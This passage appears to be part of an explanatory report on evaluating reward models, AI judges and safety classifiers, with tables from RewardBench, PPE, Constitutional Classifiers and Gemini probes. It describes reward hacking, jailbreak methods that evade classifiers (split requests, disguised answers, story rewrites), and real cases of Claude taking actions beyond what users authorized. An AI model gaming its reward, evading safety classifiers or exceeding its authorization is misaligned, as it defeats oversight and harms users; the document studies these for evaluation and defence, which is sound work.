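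The researchers then trained nine copies of Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the chosen response and less likely to write the rejected one. The copies differed only in which reward model had picked the pairs. Over six days in September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, voted on pairs of responses from the copies and three unmodified models without knowing which model wrote which. The 12,190 votes gave each model an Arena score.

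The last two columns of the table come from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark that Frick and colleagues built alongside the experiment. One part contains 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes on responses from 20 other models.

| Reward model | Arena score of the trained copy | Agreement with users, all pairs | Agreement where users chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 55.8% |
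| Athene 8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 54.0% |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 62.1% | 45.8% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 54.0% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 56.8% |
| None (Llama before training) | 1178 | – | – |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 54.7% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 61.0% | 52.4% |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 59.3% | 62.7% |

Four of the nine reward models did not improve Llama. The gap between first and last was a modest 44 points, which means the first would win about 56% of votes against the last. Among these nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results.

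These results don't show that developers should prefer reward models with low scores. All nine models came from near the top of one leaderboard, and a benchmark that separates good reward models from terrible ones may be useless for ranking the good ones. With only nine models, a correlation stronger than 0.67, positive or negative, would appear about one time in twenty even if RewardBench scores were unrelated to the results. The last four copies are within 4 points of each other, with margins of error of about 10 points, so their order is close to random. Frick and colleagues limit the finding to one base model and one training method.

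The same caution applies to PPE's record. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the Arena scores, but they looked at 12 metrics in 12 domains and identified the best predictors from the same nine results. In the table, overall agreement with users correlates with the Arena score at 0.71. Without the two Athene models, the correlation falls to 0.28, so PPE's apparent success depends heavily on one family of reward models. Some of the PPE researchers had helped to build those models, but the voting was blind, so their involvement can't have influenced the Arena scores.

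### Weak categories

Frick and colleagues also asked whether a reward model's weakest area predicts the Arena score better than its average does. They used six overlapping categories of votes: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and pairs of similar responses. They put the scores in each category on a common scale, so a model's weakest category is the one where it did worst compared with other reward models. For nearly every metric, the lower end of a model's category scores predicted the Arena score better than the middle or top did. For accuracy, the correlation reached 0.80.

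Nemotron fits the pattern. It was about average among the nine reward models on mathematics prompts but second from last on coding prompts, and the model trained with it finished last. Frick and colleagues suggest that a model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post about the same experiment, Frick, Li and colleagues connect this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better.

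This is direct evidence that doing badly on some kinds of cases matters in use, because the outcome is what people thought of the trained models. But the evidence is imprecise. With nine models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest point on a curve. There are also exceptions. OffsetBias was below the average of the nine in all six categories, yet its copy came fourth.

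The explanation is also harder to test with DPO than with other methods. Llama wrote all the responses before training began, so it could not discover a trick, earn a high score for it and then use it more often. This can make a difference, as with InternLM2 7B. On PPE's questions with checkable answers, it scored a correct program above an incorrect one only 44% of the time, worse than chance, yet the copy of Llama trained with it came third. In best-of-N sampling, however, its picks got worse when it had more answers to choose from. When it chose among Claude 3 Haiku's answers, it was right 56.5% of the time at the best N for each test and 46.2% at N = 32, averaged over five tests.

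The six categories contain ordinary user requests, and nobody picked the pairs because a judge had failed on them. The result supports checking a reward model separately on each kind of request it will handle. It doesn't show whether failures on deliberately misleading pairs predict anything.

The last column of the table, which covers pairs where users chose the shorter response, is the closest thing in PPE to an adversarial set. Users tend to prefer longer responses, and so do many judges. A baseline that favors longer responses agrees with users on 59.8% of all pairs, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models, but on only 6.1% of the pairs in this subset. Frick and colleagues left the subset out of their analysis of weak categories. Accuracy on it has a correlation of −0.36 with the Arena score. Nemotron had the highest accuracy but the lowest Arena score, while InternLM2 7B had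 the lowest accuracy and the third-highest Arena score. A correlation this weak could be chance, but there is no sign that resisting length bias led to a better trained model. Adjusting the Arena scores for length and formatting hardly changes the correlation, so users' taste for long answers doesn't seem to explain it.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. Its six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as "answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts come from users' conversations that no earlier benchmark had used. In every part except the last, the reward model has to pick the one right response from four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

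Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. The format could account for most of the drop, because a reward model must now score the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that does this 90% of the time for each wrong response, with independent errors, would do it for all three 73% of the time (0.9³). Its score would fall by 17 points even if the wrong responses were as easy to spot as before.

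To test whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in use, Malik and colleagues first had 113 reward models pick among 16 responses to each question from seven tests. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, and the tests covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general requests. The reward models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

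This is a strong result, based on far more reward models than the PPE experiment. It is strong partly because the reward models vary widely in ability, as did the thirteen judges tested on LLMBar. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to write the responses, after finding that stronger ones got so many answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less.

### RewardBench 2 and training

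Malik and colleagues also ran a more compute-intensive experiment with 17 of the reward models. They used each one to train a separate copy of Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model keeps writing new responses and learns from the reward model's scores. Before PPO, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
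|---|---|---|---|
| Nine adequate ones, matched to the trained model | 49.8–68.5% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones, matched | 6.1–41.4% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Five mismatched ones | 65.8–72.6% | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

A matched reward model was built on Tulu, the same line of models as the one being trained, and had learned from similar prompts. In this group, a very low score on RewardBench 2 was a useful warning of poor results after training. But among adequate reward models, scores on the benchmark varied by almost 19 points, while results after training varied by only 1.2 points.

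The mismatched reward models, which were either built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or trained on different prompts, did well on the benchmark but gave poor results when used to train a model. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6%, also gave the best result in best-of-16 sampling, but training with it gave a result of 54.5, barely above the starting point.

Malik and colleagues also published the same 17 reward models' scores on other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. RM-Bench varies the style and length of responses to test whether these affect how reward models score them. The correlations in the next table are calculated from the published scores. "Best 14" leaves out the three poor reward models.

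| Benchmark | With best-of-16 results, best 14 | With training results, all 17 | With training results, best 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correct answers | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| PPE, users' votes | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.29 |

Removing three reward models turns a strong positive correlation into a strong negative one on four of the five benchmarks. RewardBench can therefore be good at identifying terrible reward models even though, as Frick and colleagues found, it correlates negatively with training results among good ones.

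The reversal in this table comes from the mismatched reward models, which had the highest RewardBench scores but mediocre training results. Among the nine matched, adequate reward models, the correlation between RewardBench scores and training results is only −0.10. Mismatch may have contributed to the PPE result too, but a difference in base model can't fully explain it, because Skywork Llama 8B was built on a Llama 3.1 model, like the one Frick and colleagues trained, and the copy trained with it still did not improve.

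Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed better for their own reward models than for other people's, which may be a sign of such tuning.

RM-Bench gives some evidence that tests with misleading style can predict results in use. Across the 14 reward models, its scores correlated more strongly with best-of-16 results than RewardBench's did (0.81 against 0.43), although 14 models are too few to be sure of the difference. It predicted the training results no better than RewardBench did.

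The experiment may also understate how much a reward model's weaknesses matter. Malik and colleagues trained with several settings and reported the best version of the model from any point in training. Reward hacking tends to get worse as training goes on, so this choice could hide a later collapse. They advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to the model one intends to train, rather than using that reward model directly.

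### The part of RewardBench 2 modelled on LLMBar

The on-topic part, Focus, most closely follows LLMBar's adversarial pairs. In both, the wrong responses answer altered versions of the user's request. In one Focus case, the user asks about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong responses discuss the bombings' effects on international relations and the environment, and changes in American public opinion. Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but did not check every case this way.

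Focus scores correlated less with best-of-N results than scores on most other parts of the benchmark did, while factual accuracy scores correlated the most. Malik and colleagues attribute the low Focus correlation to the choice of tests. None of the seven directly measures whether a response stays on topic, so the low correlation doesn't mean the skill is worthless.

The way best-of-N works supports that reading. All 16 candidates are attempts at the same question, so a polished answer to a different question will rarely be among them. A reward model can therefore be bad at rejecting such answers and still perform almost as well at best-of-N selection. In an application where the model generating the answers often misreads requests, the same weakness could often lead the reward model to pick the wrong answer.

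Choosing a reward model by its Focus score can also lead to a worse choice. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same base on two collections of human and AI preferences, Skywork and Tulu. The best model trained on the Skywork data scored 93.7% on Focus and 62.9% on factual accuracy, while the best trained on the Tulu data scored 71.3% and 74.3%. Somebody who cared mainly about adversarial cases would have chosen the Skywork model, but it scored 50.0 in best-of-16 sampling, and five of the six adequate reward models trained only on the Tulu data scored higher, between 51.2 and 53.6.

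Skywork Gemma 27B, one of the nine reward models in the PPE experiment, picks the right response over three misleading alternatives in 93.2% of Focus cases. But it agreed with users on ordinary votes less often than any of the other eight models, and the copy of Llama trained on its choices did not improve.

### Later studies

Other researchers have kept finding gaps between benchmark scores and training results. For example, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with how well the trained models perform.

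*R-Align* (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and have similar scores on RewardBench 2, PPE's votes and a third benchmark. Each judge supplied the rewards for training the same 8-billion-parameter model in the same set-up. The rewards rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but with RRM-32B its average score collapsed. Two judges are a small sample, but a model that exploits a weakness in its judge should produce this pattern of rising rewards and worsening responses. The PPE experiment could not show this pattern because its responses were fixed in advance.

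*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a milder case. A model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores mainly by writing longer responses. When a 72-billion-parameter reward model was used instead, response length was much more stable, and the trained model did about 3% better on a mathematics competition. RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not always mean a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat ability, and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.

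Adversarial tests can detect weaknesses such as a preference for length, so these results are a reason to run them. But the score doesn't predict how much damage a weakness will do, because that depends on whether the model in training finds it, how much reward the model earns by exploiting it, and how long training continues. Malik and colleagues note that it also matters how widely a reward model spreads its scores over a model's responses to a request. Accuracy doesn't measure that spread, because it counts only which response scores highest.

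One remedy is to make the benchmark resemble the use more closely. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) instead weights each wrong ranking by the harm it is expected to do in training. Ordinary accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, although some do no harm and a few help. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted scores usually predicted the quality of trained models better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

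## Safety classifiers tested on attacks and on real traffic

The jailbreak audit lacked human labels for the outputs that its filter judge had cleared. A company that runs a classifier in its own product can get other evidence by counting how often the classifier blocks real users. Anthropic has published such counts and tests on attacks for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In this section, a "positive" is a harmful request, response or action, which the classifier should block.

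### The attack test

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which used two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the response as the model writes it and can cut it off. Both learned from synthetic examples that a language model wrote to fit a list of permitted and forbidden topics (the "constitution").

For the attack test, Sharma and colleagues took ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them by combining published jailbreak methods, methods from their own red-teaming, and transformations such as translation. They kept an attack only if it drew a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. This filter doesn't depend on whether the classifiers catch an attack, so it doesn't force their score down. They also set aside 5,681 attempts whose methods were absent from the training data.

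Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the work, reports a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10,000 held-out attack prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

These figures describe the classifiers and Claude together, because Claude itself refuses some attacks. If the attacks that Claude blocked on its own would also have failed with the classifiers switched on, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (1 − 4.4/86). This is the test's closest estimate of the classifiers' sensitivity. It also depends on another AI judge, which decided whether each attack had worked. An attack counted as blocked if the answer it extracted covered less than a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer.

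The success rate depends on which attacks are tested. Sharma and colleagues also sampled prompts from a bug-bounty programme that paid people for breaking an earlier prototype. Against Claude with only its safety training, about 14% of these prompts succeeded, compared with 86% of the synthetic ones. The grading rules differed, but the filter applied to the synthetic set probably explains much of the gap. Many bounty prompts had drifted so far from the original question that even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time, and the filter excluded attacks like these.

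### The traffic test

To measure the effect on ordinary users, Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, but with so few extra refusals, the test can't rule out a real increase either.

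The 0.38% figure includes any correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. Treating it as a false-positive rate assumes that all the extra refusals were of harmless conversations. That is reasonable if people rarely ask about chemical weapons. If a few of the 19 refusals were correct, the false-positive rate is slightly lower than 0.38%.

The classifiers block some users much more often than average. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, they blocked an extra 3.4%, about nine times the rate for general traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Chemists make up a small part of Claude's users, so a classifier could block most of their questions and still have a low refusal rate overall.

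The attack result and the refusal rate on real traffic also have to come from the same system. Sharma and colleagues report that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all of the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The later version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, had not been tested by those participants.

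In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week attacking a version of its safety classifiers that covered chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants, four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Classifiers can block 95% of attacks in a test and still be beaten this way, because the test counts each attack once, while an attacker who finds a method that works can keep using it.

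### From error rates to precision

Somebody who has to decide what to do about a flagged request needs to know the classifier's precision. It follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose N requests arrive and the prevalence is π. The classifier correctly flags sensitivity × πN requests and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)N. Dividing the correct flags by all flags removes N:

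precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

A hypothetical classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, or a specificity of 99.6%. The table shows how it would classify a million requests as the share of harmful ones falls.

| Share harmful | Harmful requests | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 475,000 | 2,000 | 99.6% |
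| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 3,960 | 70.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 3,996 | 19.2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | about 4,000 | 2.3% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. Its precision of 99.6% on a test set in which half the requests are harmful would be far too high an estimate for traffic in which one request in 10,000 is harmful.

When harm is this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. In the last row, catching all 100 harmful requests would raise precision only to 2.4%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to 16%.

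Whether a precision of 2.3% is acceptable depends on what happens after a request is flagged. It would be far too low for banning users. It may be good enough for choosing which requests get a closer look, since the classifier narrows a million requests to about 4,100 and keeps 95 of the 100 harmful ones.

### The 2026 successor and its unlabelled flags

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version in which a probe screens every exchange. The probe is a classifier that reads Claude's internal activations and uses very little compute. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the response together. The system then blocks or allows the exchange based on the two scores combined.

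The redesign was partly a response to new kinds of attack. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and others got the model to disguise its answer. No one could have predicted from the earlier 95% figure how the classifiers would do against methods their makers hadn't yet thought of.

In December 2025 Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, in which a classifier's verdicts normally don't affect users. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues define this figure as the proportion of queries refused, but Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, repeats the figure with the summary's label.

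The two descriptions differ because a flag rate includes correct flags as well as false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million queries. Even if all 500 were false alarms, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%, so the flag rate gives a sound upper limit on how often ordinary users' queries are wrongly flagged. It doesn't measure how much harm the system catches. The 500 flags might include 400 of the 420 harmful queries in the traffic, or 400 of 4,000, and the flag rate would be the same.

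Labelling the flagged queries would show what fraction were harmful, which is the classifier's precision. Finding the misses would mean labelling unflagged queries, and even a large sample may contain none. If five in every million unflagged queries are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of including at least one. Developers therefore use attack tests to measure sensitivity, although these tests cover only the attacks someone has included.

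Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded Claude, measured on a different model with different cut-offs. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the old design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that figure to 0.05% is about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one (0.038% and 0.036%).

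Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The rebuilt old design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four on average, and at most one about 12% of the time. The new system is therefore probably more robust, but luck could explain the difference.

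A vulnerability rate depends on the skill and persistence of the attackers as well as on the classifier, so it isn't a sensitivity. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for one of the intermediate designs, but outside experts found some using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind published a more detailed comparison in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which tested ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The table gives error rates for two Gemini models prompted to act as judges and for the probe that the researchers selected for further experiments.

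| Test prompts | Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | False alarm | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Attack requests chosen by experts | Miss | 16.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Those requests with known jailbreaks applied | Miss | 10.6% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Those requests rewritten as stories | Miss | 33.9% | 20.7% | 42.5% |

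The probe's sensitivity is 97.6% on known jailbreaks and 57.5% on the stories, although both sets start from the same requests. It is the best of the three judges on one set and the worst on the other. Reporting either figure as "sensitivity to attacks" would mislead people about the probe and how it compares with Gemini.

False alarms vary just as much. The probe wrongly flags harmless security questions, which resemble attacks, about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Kramár and colleagues deliberately used only coding prompts in this part of the test, so the ordinary prompts aren't a random sample of Gemini's traffic either.

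To choose a cut-off, the researchers weighted each kind of error. Reasoning that real attacks are rare, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a miss. They also counted it 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. With these weights, the selected probe has an overall error of 2.64%, even though it misses more than two in five of the rewritten attacks. The weights are sensible for a product with many ordinary users, but the resulting average doesn't measure how well the probe resists a determined attacker.

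### Real harmful cases and public moderation models

Both companies measured sensitivity on attacks that people or models made for testing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also includes some real dangerous cases. Claude Code is a programming agent, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks its riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorized.

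The classifier did worse on the real cases than on the synthetic ones, but the two sets involve different kinds of misbehaviour, so the gap doesn't show that synthetic tests are too easy. With about nine misses in 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee had refused them or they were flagged afterwards, so the test is open to the same verification bias as the jailbreak audit.

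Studies find that publicly available moderation models perform very differently on different datasets. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, but it missed only 3 of the 48 successful jailbreaks that Wan and colleagues labelled. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares results on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. Some of the public prompts may have been in its training data. But the new prompts didn't come from users and may have been harder, so 33.8% is no better an estimate of accuracy in use than 91.0%.

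*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) comes closer to comparing scores on a benchmark with scores on real users' posts. On GPT HateCheck, a synthetic hate-speech test, the moderation models had an average F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines precision and sensitivity. On two collections of real tweets, the highest F1 score for OpenAI's moderation model was 0.73, for offensive tweets.

Real tweets are often ambiguous, which probably makes them harder to classify and to label. F1 also falls when offensive posts become rarer, because it includes precision. A classifier that catches 90% of offensive posts and clears 90% of the others has an F1 of 0.90 if half the posts are offensive and 0.64 if a tenth are. Some of the gap between 0.92 and 0.73 could therefore come from a difference in the share of offensive posts, even if the models were just as good at recognizing offensive language in tweets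 as in the synthetic test.

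## Correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured on other cases

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can correct the pass rate the judge gives a model. The error rates usually come from a calibration set, a collection of cases that both people and the judge have labelled. The developer then applies them to a much larger test set that only the judge has graded. In this section, a "positive" is a correct answer, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

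### The correction formula

The flag-rate formula for safety classifiers also gives a judge's average pass rate, with correct answers in place of harmful queries:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

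true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. Unlike the precision correction for attack success rates, the formula also accounts for positives that the judge misses.

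The denominator is called Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the numerator.

Without a correction, the direction of the bias depends on the model's true accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If 75% of a model's answers are correct, the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. The uncorrected score is too high for any less accurate model and too low for any more accurate one.

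### Uncertainty from two datasets

The corrected rate is uncertain because both the test set and the calibration set are finite. Lee and colleagues combine the two sources:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + t²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)²c(1 − c)/m₀] / J²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n test answers and t is the corrected rate. The sensitivity s is estimated from m₁ correct calibration answers, and the specificity c from m₀ wrong ones. The published interval also includes minor adjustments for small samples.

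Suppose a judge passes 80% of 1,000 test answers, and its measured sensitivity is 95% and specificity 90% on 100 correct and 100 wrong calibration answers. The corrected rate is 82.4%, with a 95% interval of about 5.2 points either way. Running the judge on unlimited further answers would reduce that margin only to 4.3 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 200 human-labeled calibration answers. Nearly all of it comes from the sensitivity estimate, since most of the model's answers are correct. Lee and colleagues therefore label a few correct and a few wrong answers first, then divide the remaining labels unequally between the two groups. Their rule would put about 148 of the 200 labels on correct answers.

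The same people could instead grade a random sample of the test answers and ignore the judge. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the formula of Lee and colleagues implies that correcting the judge's scores is more precise than grading a sample only if both exceed about 85% and the model's true rate is not too far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

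### What has to stay the same

The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the test set as on the calibration set, though the share of correct answers may differ between the two. Lee and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both.

Using the same judge and prompt doesn't guarantee the same error rates. GPT-4 was much less accurate on LLMBar's adversarial pairs than on its natural ones with the same prompt. Lee and colleagues explain that the share of correct answers may differ between calibration and test sets because people build calibration sets to study a judge's errors, whereas test sets reflect realistic use. But a set built to study errors is likely to contain unusually hard cases, which change the error rates too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of equal error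 rates can fail if a response's length or style, or the type of prompt, affects the judge.

Error rates can also vary widely among cases that nobody selected for difficulty. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three judges that assessed whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' runs, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. The longer runs may differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges' accuracy also varied with the category of harm.

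### An adversarial calibration set

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% on the test answers, as in the earlier example. But the developer measured these rates on adversarial cases, where the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 60%. The table shows the corrected rates for several observed pass rates.

| Observed pass rate | Corrected with natural error rates | Corrected with adversarial error rates |
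|---|---|---|
| 45% | 41.2% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| 80% | 82.4% | 100% |
| 85% | 88.2% | 112.5% |

When the judge accepts 80% of the answers, correcting with the adversarial error rates gives the model an estimated accuracy of 100%. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% would reject 20% of the answers even if all of them were correct, so the formula attributes every rejection to judge error. If the judge's sensitivity on these answers is higher than 80%, some of the rejected answers were wrong and the estimate is too high.

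The lower specificity pulls the other way, because it implies that more of the passed answers are wrong. If only the specificity fell to 60%, the corrected rate would be 72.7%. Which effect wins depends on how good the model is, as a formula from Ameur and colleagues shows:

bias = [true rate × (actual − assumed sensitivity) − (1 − true rate) × (actual − assumed specificity)] / assumed J

When a model is mostly right, an error in the judge's sensitivity biases the corrected rate more than an equal error in its specificity. In the example, the bias is (0.824 × 0.15 − 0.176 × 0.30) / 0.40, or 17.6 points upward. For models with a true rate below two thirds, the same calibration set makes the corrected rate too low. It also exaggerates the differences between models, turning a 10-point gap in observed rates into 25 points instead of 12.

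A corrected rate of 112.5% is clearly wrong, but software often caps such values at 100%, which hides the problem. The confidence interval doesn't reveal it either, because it covers only sampling error. With 10,000 test answers and 1,000 adversarial calibration cases of each kind, the interval would run from about 93% to 100% and miss the true rate of 82.4%.

Selecting calibration cases because the judge got them wrong is even worse. If the set contains only such cases, the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity are both zero, and the formula turns an observed 80% into 20%.

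The consequences are most serious when a pass-or-fail decision depends on the result. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. The test converts that limit into the highest share of answers that the judge may reject, then subtracts a margin for sampling error. If at most 10% of answers may be wrong, the judge in the example may reject up to 13.5% before the margin is subtracted. With the adversarial error rates, that threshold becomes 24%. A model that gets 17.6% of its answers wrong and has 20% rejected would fail under the first threshold but could pass under the second. The test's guarantee requires calibration cases from the same population as the test answers.

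### One calibration set for several models

This problem can arise even without adversarial cases. When developers compare two models, they may have human labels for only one of them and use the judge's error rates on that model to correct both models' scores. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The study used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

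The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. PPI++ is another way to combine human labels with a judge's verdicts.

| Subject | True lead | Raw judge scores | Qwen's error rates used for both | Each model's own error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
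| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a deficit of 33 points (95% interval −49 to −19). With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the deficit was 21.8 points. The first judge, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Because the correction applied the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to Gemma, it counted many of the judge's wrong rejections as Gemma's errors and put Gemma's accuracy at 24% instead of 77%. This is the reverse of the adversarial example, because here the correction overestimated the judge's accuracy and so underestimated the model's.

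In law, the judge's raw scores gave an accurate gap between the two models only by luck. The judge put their accuracies at 72% and 70%, when they were really 33% and 31%. Both scores happened to be about 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled in the comparison.

Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a corrected comparison: whether J is high enough for each model, and whether the difference in J between the models (ΔJ) is close to zero. Both checks gave clear warnings in biology, where J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics and engineering, the interval for ΔJ included zero, but the shared correction still gave misleading results. Fiedler therefore treats the checks as warning signs, and passing them doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe.

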